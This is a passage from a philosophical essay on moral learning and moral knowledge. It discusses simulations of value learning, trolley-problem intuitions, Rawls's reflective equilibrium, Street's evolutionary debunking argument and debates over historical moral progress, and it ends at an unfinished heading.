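Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then ran the model over many generations, beginning with people who cared mainly about their kin and their own group. In each generation, some people formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. When these attachments were random, little changed if only 5% of people formed one. At 15%, impartial principles, which favour everyone, took over after many generations, and at 25% they dominated after three. When people instead became attached mostly to those they met often, impartial principles took about ten generations to draw level with the narrower ones, even at 25%. Without internal alignment, people's principles hardly changed, whatever percentage formed these attachments.

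In one simulation by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a society that began with impartial principles kept them even when new attachments formed mostly inside groups. They call this a ratchet. Someone who already values everybody has no need to change her principles when she grows fond of a neighbour. But that simulation included only affection. In another, a learner with impartial principles came to hate one person and narrowed her principles to fit. They add that, through external alignment, a saint can widen people's values and a demagogue can narrow them.

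These results show what such mechanisms could do, not what has changed any actual society. The model also has no measure of whether a set of weights is correct. The same process leads one learner to care about all of humanity and another to favor her own group. Judging that only the first has learned something requires a standard from outside the model, such as Railton's first mark.

### Rules from a few examples

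The model is about weighing people's welfare, but many people also accept rules that forbid certain acts whatever the results. Some of these rules depend on fine distinctions, such as between doing and allowing harm, or between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. Children pick these up early, although adults mostly comment on particular acts, as in "You should not have hit your brother". Some psychologists concluded that the distinctions must be innate. Shaun Nichols and colleagues replied in 2016 that a learner with simple Bayesian assumptions can infer rules against acts but not omissions, or against intended but not foreseen harm, from very few specific examples (reported in Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, 2018, *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*).

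Suppose a girl starting school wonders whether the rule is "don't drop litter" or the wider "don't leave litter on the floor", which would also forbid walking past it. Suppose also that there are ten ways of dropping litter and ten ways of failing to pick it up, and that the teacher scolds breaches of the rule at random. The girl hears the teacher scold three children, all for dropping litter. The probability of those three particular breaches being scolded is (1/10)³ under the narrow rule and (1/20)³ under the wide one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, because under the wide rule she would have expected to hear somebody scolded for walking past.

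But the teacher's scoldings may not be a random sample of violations. If acts of dropping are easier to notice than other violations, the child will infer a narrower rule than the one in force. Even if she inferred the rule perfectly, she would learn only which rule the adults follow. Many consequentialists think the difference between doing and allowing harm has no importance in itself. If they are right, adults are wrong to treat it as important in itself, even though children learn the distinction from them quickly and accurately.

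### Trolleys in the classroom

Railton thinks that adults' moral intuitions often contain more knowledge than they can put into words. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, with two forms of contraception, and are happy about it afterwards. Most people said it was wrong, and many could not say why. Railton replies with the case of a brother and sister who play Russian roulette one evening and also come to no harm. Everyone can see that they were wrong to take that risk. People who condemned the first pair may likewise have sensed that the two were taking a serious risk, even though it turned out well.

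The psychologist Fiery Cushman uses model-free learning to explain why people judge two "trolley problems" differently. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people would pull the lever, but most would not push the man. He argues that people have learned from experience that shoving others does harm, so the thought of a shove feels bad even when it would save lives, but they have no such experience with pulling levers.

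Railton gave students in his introductory ethics classes further cases. In Beckon, you wave to a large man on the far side of the track, who steps forward trustingly and stops the trolley with his body. In Wave, you signal to the five workers to jump clear, but a sixth man sees you too and steps into the trolley's path. In Bus, you are getting off a crowded bus when a suicide bomber runs at the closing doors. You can shove the man beside you into the bomber, which kills them both but saves the five passengers the bomber would have killed. Railton also asked how much students would trust a friend who had done each of these things.

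| Case | Should do it | Should not | Would trust the friend more | The same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 13% | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 59% | 0% | 21% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 58% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Wave | 87% | 13% | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Bus | 70% | 28% | 41% | 39% | 20% |

A stored dislike of shoving does not explain this pattern well. The answers for Beckon match those for Footbridge, although nobody shoves anyone in Beckon, and most students approved of the shove in Bus. Railton suggests that the students were picturing the kind of person who could bring himself to do such a thing. He cites studies in which people who were more willing to push the man in Footbridge scored higher on scales of psychopathy. About four in ten students said that they should push, but none would have trusted a friend more for doing it, so they were not simply distrusting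 anyone who did what they thought wrong.

Railton says these informal polls were far from any approved experimental protocol. Each figure comes from 33 to 45 students, who answered anonymously with remotes and saw how the class had voted. They sometimes considered several cases in one session. Bus also differs from Footbridge in many ways besides the one that interests Railton. For example, everyone in the city shares the danger in Bus.

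Even if Railton is right about what the students sensed, it was something about the person who pushes, and the students had been asked about the act of pushing. They may have answered a related question instead, like the people who judged how common words were by how easily the words came to mind. A virtue theorist would say that the two questions are closely connected, since the right act is the one a good person would be willing to do. Railton does not conclude that pushing is wrong, and by the end of one term, 56% of his students said that they should push.

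### What the learner had to learn from

Greene accepts that sophisticated learning produces many intuitions, and thinks that he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis. But he argues that even a good learner needs training cases that resemble those she will later face, and feedback that fits what she values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may fish badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. And if her instructor praises her for catching fish she doesn't want, she will get better at catching those fish with practice.

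Greene thinks that people's reaction to Footbridge goes wrong in the first way. Their horror at violence against an innocent person comes from ordinary life, where such violence nearly always does more harm than good. Footbridge stipulates that the violence will have the best results, so Greene sees no reason to trust the horror there. He mocks philosophers who do trust it by imagining a rat that has eaten its fill, keeps pressing the lever, and explains that it is acting from duty.

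To illustrate the second fault, Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot taste. Each meal strengthens the rat's belief that the food is good. Greene thinks something similar happens in disputes between groups, such as those over abortion or the death penalty. A person gets warm looks for saying what her friends say and cold ones for doubting it. The more sensitive she is to these signals, the more thoroughly she will absorb her group's view. He thinks intuition serves people fairly well in everyday dealings within a group, where most agree that they should not lie, steal or break promises.

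Railton agrees that experience can mislead. A child learns from one family in one part of one society, and takes in its prejudices. Children from groups that the society looks down on often take in these prejudices too. His remedy is wider experience, especially of working with people from other groups towards a shared goal. Greene puts more trust in explicit reasoning about consequences.

Railton argues that the aversion to pushing is more than a habit. If his cellar light stayed broken for weeks, he would stop flipping the switch, but philosophers have thought about Footbridge for decades and pushing still seems worse to them. This argument is not decisive, because he would lose his habit by repeatedly flipping the switch and getting no light, while the philosophers have only thought about pushing and have never seen it save five people. Greene allows that some intuitions may come from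 an unconscious model instead of a habit, but he expects those intuitions to be nearly as hard to revise as habits. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, for example, sentences that followed the new rules would still sound wrong the next day.

Greene goes on to argue that all this favours consequentialism, which is a bigger step. The sources of people's horror at pushing a man in front of a trolley may be a poor guide to which act has the best results, but a deontologist is asking whether you may use his body to stop the trolley. Greene may have shown that her horror is poor evidence for her view, but he has not shown that the view is false. He acknowledges that his own starting point, that it is better for more people to be happy, is also a basic claim about value. It is more flexible because, as he points out, it is about outcomes rather than particular kinds of act, but that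 does not make it true.

His account of feedback has a similar limit. He calls feedback good when it fits the values of whoever makes the final judgement, so a mother who valued only obedience would get excellent feedback from a school that rewarded it. Like Pizarro and Uhlmann's test for heuristics, his test can identify only judgements that are mistaken by a person's own standards.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that even if sophisticated learning lies behind our intuitions, philosophers may not use an intuition as a premise without giving some reason to trust it. Railton could accept this. He tries to give such a reason when he discusses trust in the trolley cases, though for a conclusion about people's characters.

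Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, is more hopeful about feelings. He argues that a person whose emotions often mislead her can still form reliable moral beliefs by relying on them, if she notices warning signs. Suppose the parent is furious with her son for being late. If she is also a little ashamed of her fury, remembers that she has been irritable since lunch, or sees her husband look startled, she can hold off concluding that the boy has behaved badly. This should catch many passing errors. It would help less with a mistake that everyone around her shares, because nobody would look startled and she would feel no shame.

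### Learning what is good and learning what is approved

The parent once thought that obedience was the best quality in a child. Suppose she learned this from her neighbours, who smiled at children who did as they were told and went quiet around those who argued. She may have become better each year at predicting what would please the neighbours, but this didn't teach her how obedient children were doing at age twenty.

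In *Is Morality a Gadget?*, the psychologist Heyes (2019) distinguishes learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at them, even if the people she looks at are bad at recognising faces themselves. But she can't learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read, because learning to read means acquiring an ability that the others already have. Heyes complains that research on moral learning tends to blur this difference.

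Heyes also points out that people can pass on their norms without teaching them, because norms can "leak out" through emotional reactions. For example, a child who is working out whom to bow to might bow to a large classmate, see the adults look puzzled, and drop the idea that one bows to anybody bigger, even if the adults didn't mean to correct him.

Her distinction only partly matches the one between the good and the approved. Children in West Africa learn from adults a correct way to prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Somebody who tried to find a safe method alone would probably die first. A child who learns about other people may learn only what they approve of, like a newcomer who notices which jokes get laughs. But when a child picks up a norm from other people's reactions, those reactions reflect what those people get wrong as well as what they know.

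Railton has evidence that children do more than absorb approval. By the age of three or four, children in many cultures treat hitting as more serious than breaking a school rule, and they resist doing harm even when an adult in charge says it is allowed. He thinks they work this out for themselves, because few parents explicitly reward them for telling the two apart. Heyes's point about leaking weakens this argument. Adults wince when one child hurts another and only sigh when a child talks out of turn, and children could learn the difference from those reactions.

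Heyes also questions some of his evidence about babies. In one series of experiments, infants preferred a shape that helped another shape up a hill to one that pushed it back down. She reports that researchers outside the original laboratory have found this preference in only 37% of their experiments. In the original study, the helper also appeared with a bouncing movement, which may be what the babies liked.

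Railton's most telling example is of children who, from about the age of six, refuse to eat meat although their families eat it. They are more likely than children from vegetarian families to give the suffering of animals as their reason. Some may have got the idea from a friend or a picture book, which would still be learning from others. But they keep refusing meat even though the people whose approval matters most to them eat it, so they must have learned something other than what their families approve of. Their independence does not show that they are right about meat, since a child who refused carrots because she had decided on her own that they feel pain would be just as independent.

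## What could show that a moral judgement is mistaken

Evidence can show that a moral judgement rests on a factual mistake. If a child refuses to eat carrots because she thinks they feel pain, a botanist can tell her that carrots have no nerves. It is harder to correct a child who knows what pigs feel and thinks it doesn't matter. Someone who doubts a thermometer can test it in melting ice or compare it with one that works differently, but someone who doubts a moral judgement seems able to check it only against other moral judgements, their own or other people's.

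### Noise and bias

Comparing judgements helps more with noise, or random error, than with bias, or error in one direction, because only noise averages out. Suppose the parent has read her son's diary and asks her friends how wrong this was on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the correct answer is 6. Each friend's answer includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2, depending on the friend's mood and what else happened that day. But the friends are all parents too and tend to excuse her, so their answers centre on 5, which is a shared bias of 1.

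If she averages n separate answers, the variance of the noise falls from 4 to 4/n, but the bias stays the same. The typical error of the average (its root mean square) is therefore

√(1 + 4/n)

This is 2.24 for one friend, 1.41 for four and 1.02 for 100, and it never falls below 1. With enough friends, her answer would be very precise but still wrong by a point.

She could detect the noise without knowing the correct answer, because her friends would disagree with one another. She could not detect the bias this way, because their answers would scatter around 5 just as unbiased answers would scatter around 6. To find the bias, she would need a check that did not have the same bias.

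### Like cases, facts and the other side

Suppose the parent grounds her son for a week when he comes home late in March, and for a day when he does the same in May. If nothing relevant had changed, at least one punishment was wrong, though she cannot work out which from consistency alone. Comparing like cases reduces noise. It can also expose a bias that affects only some cases, such as judging a lie trivial when her son tells it and serious when his friend does. But it cannot expose a bias that affects every case equally, because her judgements would still be consistent. She also needs some moral view to decide which cases are alike.

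Factual information can remove a bias that everyone shares, because there are independent ways to check facts. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) gives the example of the Inquisition, which justified itself by claiming that heretics' teaching increased the number of the damned, and replies that there is no acceptable evidence for this. Everyone who believed the claim erred in the same direction, so consulting more believers would not have exposed the mistake, but asking for evidence might have. Such evidence would not have swayed an inquisitor who thought that heresy deserved death whatever its effects.

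Taking the other side's view mainly corrects a bias towards oneself. The philosopher John Rawls wanted a judge to imagine each interest in a dispute as if it were his own, without assuming that other people's interests are worth only what they would be worth to him. If the parent and her friends all imagined their own mothers reading their diaries, they might stop excusing her. But someone who thinks that foreigners count for little could imagine their interests vividly and still give them little weight. Rawls rules this out by requiring the judge to care equally about every interest, but many people would say that is already a moral requirement.

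### Judging under good conditions

Rawls built these checks into a procedure. He first described competent judges, who have at least normal intelligence, know the facts, look for reasons on both sides, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also understand the interests at stake, from experience or imagination.

He then selected their "considered judgements". A judgement counts only if the judge has nothing to fear or gain from it, the conflict of interests is real, and everyone concerned has had a chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and must not have reached the judgement by deliberately applying an ethical principle. Competent judges must also mostly agree on similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, none of their judgements count.

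Rawls wanted to test principles by whether they fit the judgements of competent judges, so he could not choose the judges by the principles they held. He therefore defined competence by sympathy and by qualities that help people find things out in general.

Good conditions reduce the noise from anger or haste and the bias from self-interest. Rawls also expected individual predilections to cancel out over many judges and cases. This is reasonable for predilections that differ from judge to judge, but not for shared ones, because a prejudice that every competent judge holds would pass his test of agreement.

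His requirement of certainty can protect a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who still feels some hesitant attraction to equality and liberty. Discarding every judgement he is unsure of would remove the ones most likely to correct him.

### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls later developed this approach into the method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements to each other until they agree. Suppose the parent thinks reading the diary was fine, but also that people are entitled to private thoughts. She might give up the judgement, or she might limit the principle, for instance by allowing parents to look when a child is in danger. In 1951 Rawls had already noticed that people sometimes give up a judgement because it conflicts with a principle. For example, people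 often blame others for traits they could not have chosen to lack, but many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it is unfair.

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, observes that reflective equilibrium is a familiar kind of scientific method under a new name. Scientists fit a theory to their observations and may reject some stray ones as noise. A straight line fitted through scattered points is often closer to the truth than most of the points are, but if every point is one unit too high, the line will be too.

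This is a serious problem for narrow reflective equilibrium, which fits principles to a person's initial judgements and allows only minor changes to them. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology and free will. Norman Daniels added that these theories should have some support apart from the judgements they are meant to test. If the parent's only reason for believing that nobody is responsible for their choices is that she hates to see anyone badly off, that belief gives no further support to her views about helping the poor. If she believes it for reasons from physics, it might expose a bias in her views about punishment.

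Wide reflective equilibrium can remove some biases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions allow a person to change her moral outlook completely. But she accepts a principle or theory only if it convinces her, so a bias that affects what she finds convincing may survive.

### Agreement reached independently

The formula for the parent's friends applies when their random errors are independent. Suppose the friends have talked the matter over, so that any two friends' errors have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the noise in their average is then 4 × (0.25 + 0.75/n). For 100 friends this is 1.03, so the typical error is √(1 + 1.03), or about 1.42, which is no better than for four friends who haven't discussed it.

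Agreement is also better evidence when people's biases differ. Teenagers would probably judge the parent too harshly, so an average that included them might be closer to 6. But some biases may be shared by all humans, and asking a wider range of people would not remove those.

### Calibrating intuitions

Cummins thinks that moral philosophers cannot tell whether their intuitions (their immediate judgements about cases) have such a bias. Irikefe recounts his argument in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at something of known size, shape and colour to see how it distorted things.

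To calibrate intuitions in the same way, philosophers would need correct answers from some other source. They could not use experts' intuitions, because nobody has calibrated those either. Testing intuitions only on cases where everyone already agrees would be pointless. A complete theory of the subject would supply the answers, but anyone who had one would no longer need intuitions. Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

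Irikefe replies that eyesight would also fail Cummins's test. An ophthalmologist who tests a patient's eyes relies on her own, and if a colleague has tested hers, somebody must have tested the colleague's. Brian Weatherson suggested that the senses can check one another, as when touch confirms sight, but by Cummins's standard touch needs calibrating too. Logic has the same problem, since nobody can test a rule of inference without making inferences. Rawls compared ethics with the study of inductive logic, which looks for the principles behind people's everyday judgements about what the evidence supports.

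So Cummins asks for more than any basic source of knowledge can provide. Morality still differs from the senses. Sight and touch use different organs and are unlikely to make the same mistake, and a person who misjudges a step will fall. The parent and her friends may have taken their views from the same kind of upbringing, and they may never find out that they were wrong.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a less demanding kind of calibration in 2012. It requires some answers that are already trustworthy, and an account of how the instrument works that gives a reason to trust it elsewhere. Galileo, for example, could test his telescope on towers before pointing it at the Moon. Weinberg and colleagues doubt that philosophers can yet calibrate intuitions this way. Irikefe thinks they can, by starting from easy everyday judgements, such as that a certain act is cruel. He holds that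 people use the same ability to judge philosophers' cases, at least if the cases could easily happen.

As evidence of a connection, he cites a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues. Participants who thought it less wrong to push the man in Footbridge also tended to think business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses, less wrong (a correlation of 0.31). This suggests that answers to invented cases are related to everyday moral attitudes, but not that either is accurate. If the easy judgements share a bias, this kind of calibration will pass it on to the hard ones.

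### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that moral realists have to worry about this kind of bias because evolution shaped everyone's values. She targets a strict form of realism, which holds that value is independent of all our attitudes, even those we would have after reflection.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
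2. Realists must say whether this influence had any relation to the independent truths they believe in.
3. If it had none, our values match those truths only by coincidence, and most of them are probably mistaken.
4. That is too hard to believe.
5. If there was a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths.
6. But the best scientific explanation of our values does not mention such truths.
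7. So we should reject realism.

Street supports the first step by pointing out that a creature that took danger to its life as a reason to do something would not have survived long, while one that valued its offspring would have left more of them. People almost everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Street thinks that selection shaped these beliefs indirectly, through simpler tendencies that influenced what people came to believe, some of which chimpanzees share. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for.

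Street compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that people can correct their course by reflecting on their values. Street replies that reflection consists of testing some value judgements by others. If selection distorted all of them, the judgements used as tests are distorted too. On this view, reflective equilibrium could not correct the distortion.

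The fifth and sixth steps compare two explanations. Noticing predators helped our ancestors avoid being eaten, but it is much less clear how noticing an independent truth about value would have helped them. The simpler explanation is that people who thought they should care for their children did so and left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. This also explains the tendency to treat outsiders worse. Many people now reject that tendency, so a realist can hardly explain it as the recognition of a truth.

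Realists like Boyd answer this by saying that the good is a natural property with effects, so people could have noticed it as they noticed predators. Street replies that these realists still have to work out which natural property the good is, and that they will rely on their evolved values to do so.

Her own constructivism avoids the coincidence. People value their children partly because of evolution, and their children's lives are valuable because that attitude survives scrutiny in light of their other attitudes. But on this view, a leaning that everyone shared and that survived all reflection would not be a bias, because there would be no independent standard for it to depart from.

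Street calls her evolutionary claims speculations and says her argument is conditional on them. But the argument needs only their general outline, which is plausible. Realists have mostly questioned what follows from that outline.

### A third factor

Some realists point to historical convergence in moral views. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, instead offers an evolutionary explanation. He agrees that realists must explain why people's beliefs about value correlate with independent truths. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that one set of facts may correlate with another because it causes or constitutes the other, but Enoch's version of realism rules out both. He therefore looks for a third factor that could explain the correlation, just as two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both.

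Enoch explains the match between what people value and what is good by appealing to survival. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of the things people value will be good, because selection led people to value things that help them survive. Our ancestors did not need to perceive any moral truths, so Enoch can accept Street's scientific explanation and still deny that the match is a coincidence. The match would only be rough, but reflection could improve it, because the judgements people rely on when they reflect would no longer be mostly distorted.

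Critics object that Enoch assumes what he has to show. His premise that survival is good is itself a value judgement, and natural selection would have made us find it obvious whether or not it was true.

Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, defends a similar assumption in reply to a sceptic who claims that an evolutionary explanation of our moral judgements shows them to be insensitive to moral truth. Suppose someone judges that Jones acted wrongly in torturing a man, because it caused unwanted agony. If the agony is what made it wrong, her judgement is sensitive to the moral truth, since she would not have condemned the act if it had been harmless. This reply assumes that torture is wrong. Sinclair admits that it is unsettling but thinks it is fair, because the sceptic's inference fails if there is a possible case in which the evolutionary explanation holds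 and the judgement is sensitive.

Enoch could defend himself in the same way. His explanation shows that realism and evolution are compatible, which answers anyone who says they are not. It does not give someone who already doubts her values a new reason to trust them. Street imagines people who evolved more like social insects and think their own survival is good only insofar as it serves the community. They could assume they are right and explain equally well why selection had made their values reliable. Neither explanation would show whether they or we had started from the right value.

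### When origins count in favour of a belief

The philosopher Richard Joyce compares evolution to a pill. If you discovered that someone had slipped you a pill that made you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, the belief might still be true, but you should doubt it until you had other evidence. Joyce thinks evolutionary explanations put all moral beliefs in this position, because the truth of the beliefs plays no part in the explanations. Sinclair points out that this alone is not enough to undermine a belief, since we are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why we believe it.

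Victor Kumar argues that explaining where a moral belief came from can vindicate it as well as undermine it. People can always invent good reasons for a change of mind afterwards, but if research on learning shows that they changed their minds in response to their circumstances, their reasons are more than rationalisations. For example, the parent stopped correcting her son in company after a teacher told her that other boys mimicked him for days afterwards. Her justification is that the correction was hurting him, and if evidence of the hurt also changed her mind, the explanation supports the justification. The explanation would not support it if she had stopped because a neighbour sneered at strict mothers.

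This kind of vindication can show that she responded to her son's distress, but it rests on the assumption that his distress matters. It also does not show that intuitions are trustworthy in general, because it is based on what a person learned in a particular case.

Explanations that undermine moral beliefs seem to work best in particular cases. Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that attempts to discredit moral beliefs wholesale face a dilemma. Either the suspect influence is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it does not make them unjustified. For example, the wording of a question may slightly shift people's answers about theft without being the reason they think theft is wrong. Compassion may be a main reason people condemn cruelty, but it is not obviously a bad one.

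The parent's old belief in obedience is more open to doubt if she got it from neighbours who would have approved of obedient children whether or not obedience did the children any good. Learning this would give her a reason to doubt the belief, but only because she cares whether obedience was good for her son.

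## Moral progress as better knowledge of an unchanged good

A parent who stops believing in obedience may feel that she has discovered something that was always true. Many people think of the end of slavery in the same way. They would say that slavery was always wrong, that people took a long time to see this, and that they abolished it once enough of them did. On this account, the good stayed the same while people's judgement of it improved, and their conduct followed their judgement.

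### Three claims about the end of slavery

This account claims that the world got better when slavery ended, that people's judgement of slavery became more accurate, and that people adopted the new judgement partly because it was true.

The world can get better without anyone's judgement improving. Sauer and colleagues give the example of murder, which has become much rarer in Europe since about 1450. Buchanan and Powell think this happened largely because states got better at keeping the peace, not because people suddenly became less inclined to kill each other. The broad conception of moral progress counts any morally desirable change, so it includes the fall in murders. Buchanan and Powell's narrow conception includes the fall only if people's moral powers had something to do with it.

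A moral judgement can also become more accurate for reasons unrelated to its truth. Suppose a mayor bans dog-fighting because her rival makes money from it, and the town's children grow up thinking that dog-fighting is wrong. The children's view corrects their grandparents' mistake, but it would have spread just as easily if dogs felt no pain.

Realists, expressivists and constructivists can all say that the end of slavery was an improvement and that people judge slavery better than they used to. They disagree mainly about whether the truth of the new judgement explains anything.

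In Michele Moody-Adams's version of the account, moral progress doesn't require anyone to discover a new value. She argues that people's moral beliefs improve when they understand more deeply a concept they already have, such as justice. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, describes a case that fits this account. In 1780, a slave in Massachusetts called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's constitution, which asserted that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom on the ground that slavery violated the constitution, and she won. The court only had to accept that a principle already in the constitution applied to her.

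This version explains how reformers can persuade people who disagree with them, by appealing to something those people already believe. It is less clear how to tell a deeper grasp of a concept from a change of concept. A slaveholder could have said that the constitution's framers never meant to include Bett, and that the court had given their words a new meaning. Some improvements also seem to need new concepts. Sauer and colleagues mention sexual harassment, which let people understand and describe an injustice they had struggled to put into words. Moody-Adams could answer that the older concept of unfair treatment already covered this injustice.

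She thinks claims about moral progress make sense only for a particular practice or society, but the philosopher Michael Huemer makes one about nearly the whole world.

### Huemer's argument from history

Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history supports moral realism because societies have been converging on liberal values. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

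Medieval courts could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages. Over the past four hundred years, most of the world has abolished torture. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and Huemer counts about half as democracies today. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. He also notes that people once admired conquerors enough to call them "the Great", but would now be more likely to see them as criminals.

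Huemer thinks that rival explanations cannot account for how recent these changes are, or why they all go in the same direction. He considers three possibilities for an explanation by natural selection. If liberal values help people leave descendants, it is strange that they did not become dominant during the two hundred thousand years before recorded history. If they do not help, natural selection may explain why people used to be illiberal, but not why they changed. If they have only recently begun to help, the change has been too fast. The United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, and nobody thinks this happened because racists had begun to have fewer children.

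Culture can change more quickly, but Huemer thinks that "our culture changed" mostly restates what needs explaining. If slavery ended because it did not suit industrial economies, a different cause must explain why women gained the vote, another why torture fell out of favour, and so on. He finds it hard to believe that so many separate causes happened to push towards a single coherent outlook.

Huemer's own explanation starts from the assumption that people can know some moral truths by reason, as they know truths of mathematics. Emotion, self-interest and upbringing distort people's judgement, but some people's less than others'. Hardly anyone can reject the whole outlook of her society, but a relatively unbiased person may get a little closer to the truth than her neighbours. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but would not extend it to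 atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win arguments because they are more rational than their opponents. They also tend to be writers, professors or leaders, because the intelligence that helps them recognise a prejudice also helps them get influential jobs. Once a society has accepted their view, the next generation of reformers can start from there. After Locke's toleration had become normal, it was easier to see that atheists deserved it too.

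Huemer does not think that the injustice of slavery caused anything, since in his view moral facts have no causal powers. He thinks it explains the abolition of slavery by making it predictable:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So it was probable that people would eventually come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
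5. So it was probable that people would eventually abolish slavery.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. The mechanism of influential reformers supports that step only if influential people are less biased about morals, not merely cleverer or better educated. Professors and politicians have their own interests and prejudices, and they could spread a shared mistake as efficiently as a truth. Huemer himself points to Aristotle's views on slavery, and Aristotle was both intelligent and influential. Huemer could reply that Aristotle's society was too far from the moral truth for him to reach it fully, but then a thinker's intelligence is weak evidence that he was right.

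### Explanations without moral truth

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there has been a trend towards liberal values, though he thinks it less solid than Huemer does. The twentieth century included two world wars and genocide, and the trend looks smoother when people choose examples from a Western point of view. But he denies that the trend requires a great coincidence, because the changes were not independent.

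Hopster argues that the changes on Huemer's list were linked, which makes it less improbable that they occurred together by chance. Ten coins tossed separately have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all landing heads, but if they are glued heads up to a board and the board is tossed, the chance is about 1 in 2. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism encouraged each other. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality in the United States borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries copied, pressured and bargained with one another. Nearly all of them came to endorse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 through negotiations at the United Nations, after a war that had affected much of the world. Many societies also became richer, healthier, better educated and more industrial over the same period, and similar circumstances tend to produce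 similar problems and similar norms for solving them.

Mutual influence can explain why the changes went in the same direction, but Hopster grants that it does not explain why that direction was liberal. For that he relies partly on the lessons people drew from events such as Nazi rule, and partly on consistency reasoning, in which a person notices that she treats two similar cases differently and revises one of her judgements. A dog owner who condemns dog-fighting but eats factory-farmed meat might change her mind about the meat when a friend asks her what the difference is. Hopster admits that she could also become consistent by deciding that dog-fighting is acceptable. So consistency reasoning can explain why people became more liberal only in combination with their other attitudes.

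Hopster's account explains the timing of abolition better than Huemer's. People had argued against slavery long before the abolitionist movement gained momentum. Drawing on work by Nigel Pleasants, Hopster argues that abolitionists succeeded when the market economy offered wage labour as a workable alternative. Huemer could say that having an alternative removed a bias, because it is easier to see that a practice is wrong once you can do without it. That seems possible, but the new economy would then explain why people changed their minds when they did, and the injustice of slavery would explain only why their new view was correct.

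Cofnas gives a rival explanation based on self-interest and empathy. He also thinks Huemer's history starts too late. Anthropologists have found that nomadic hunter-gatherers do not let one man give orders to another and share meat among the whole group. Cofnas infers that people lived this way for most of human history, at least within their own groups, because the majority did not want a bully in charge. Farming then made large armies and steep hierarchies possible, and hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed the others. He sees the recent trend as partly a return to the older arrangement, and argues that oppressed people never liked oppression and have pushed for better treatment whenever they had the power.

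Their success can encourage others. After French revolutionaries declared the rights of man, Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman. Cofnas asks why the men did not apply equality to women if a moral truth about it had moved them. Bett's lawsuit fits his explanation too, since she had an interest in being free. But her interest does not count against Moody-Adams's description of the case, because a person can want to be free, notice that an accepted principle entitles her to freedom, and be right about the principle.

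Cofnas uses empathy to explain why people with nothing to gain came to oppose slavery. He thinks empathy grows stronger as life becomes safer. People who seldom see violence become more sensitive to it, so they object first to burning criminals at the stake, then to hanging them in public, and eventually to hanging them at all. He denies that empathy detects moral truth, because biologists can explain its evolution by the benefits of caring for relatives and exchanging favours. This is a version of Street's argument about evolved values, and realists who answer her can give Cofnas the same reply.

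Cofnas also shows that changes in conduct can be poor evidence of changes in belief. The murder rate in the United States fell by about half between the 1990s and when he wrote, but nobody would say that Americans had become more opposed to murder. He quotes a warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with a very high rate of death in war, who said that his people were tired of fighting but could not trust their enemies to stop. They already knew that killing is bad but lacked a way to make peace.

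Cofnas concludes that convergence on its own favours neither realism nor anti-realism. Suppose someone initially considers the two equally likely, and believes the trend was 80% likely to occur if realism is true and 20% likely if it is false. Learning of the trend should raise her confidence in realism from 50% to 80%. If Cofnas then persuades her that the trend was 80% likely either way, her confidence should return to 50%. He can therefore remove Huemer's evidence for realism without refuting realism itself.

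### Arvan's reply, and a wider version of Street's dilemma

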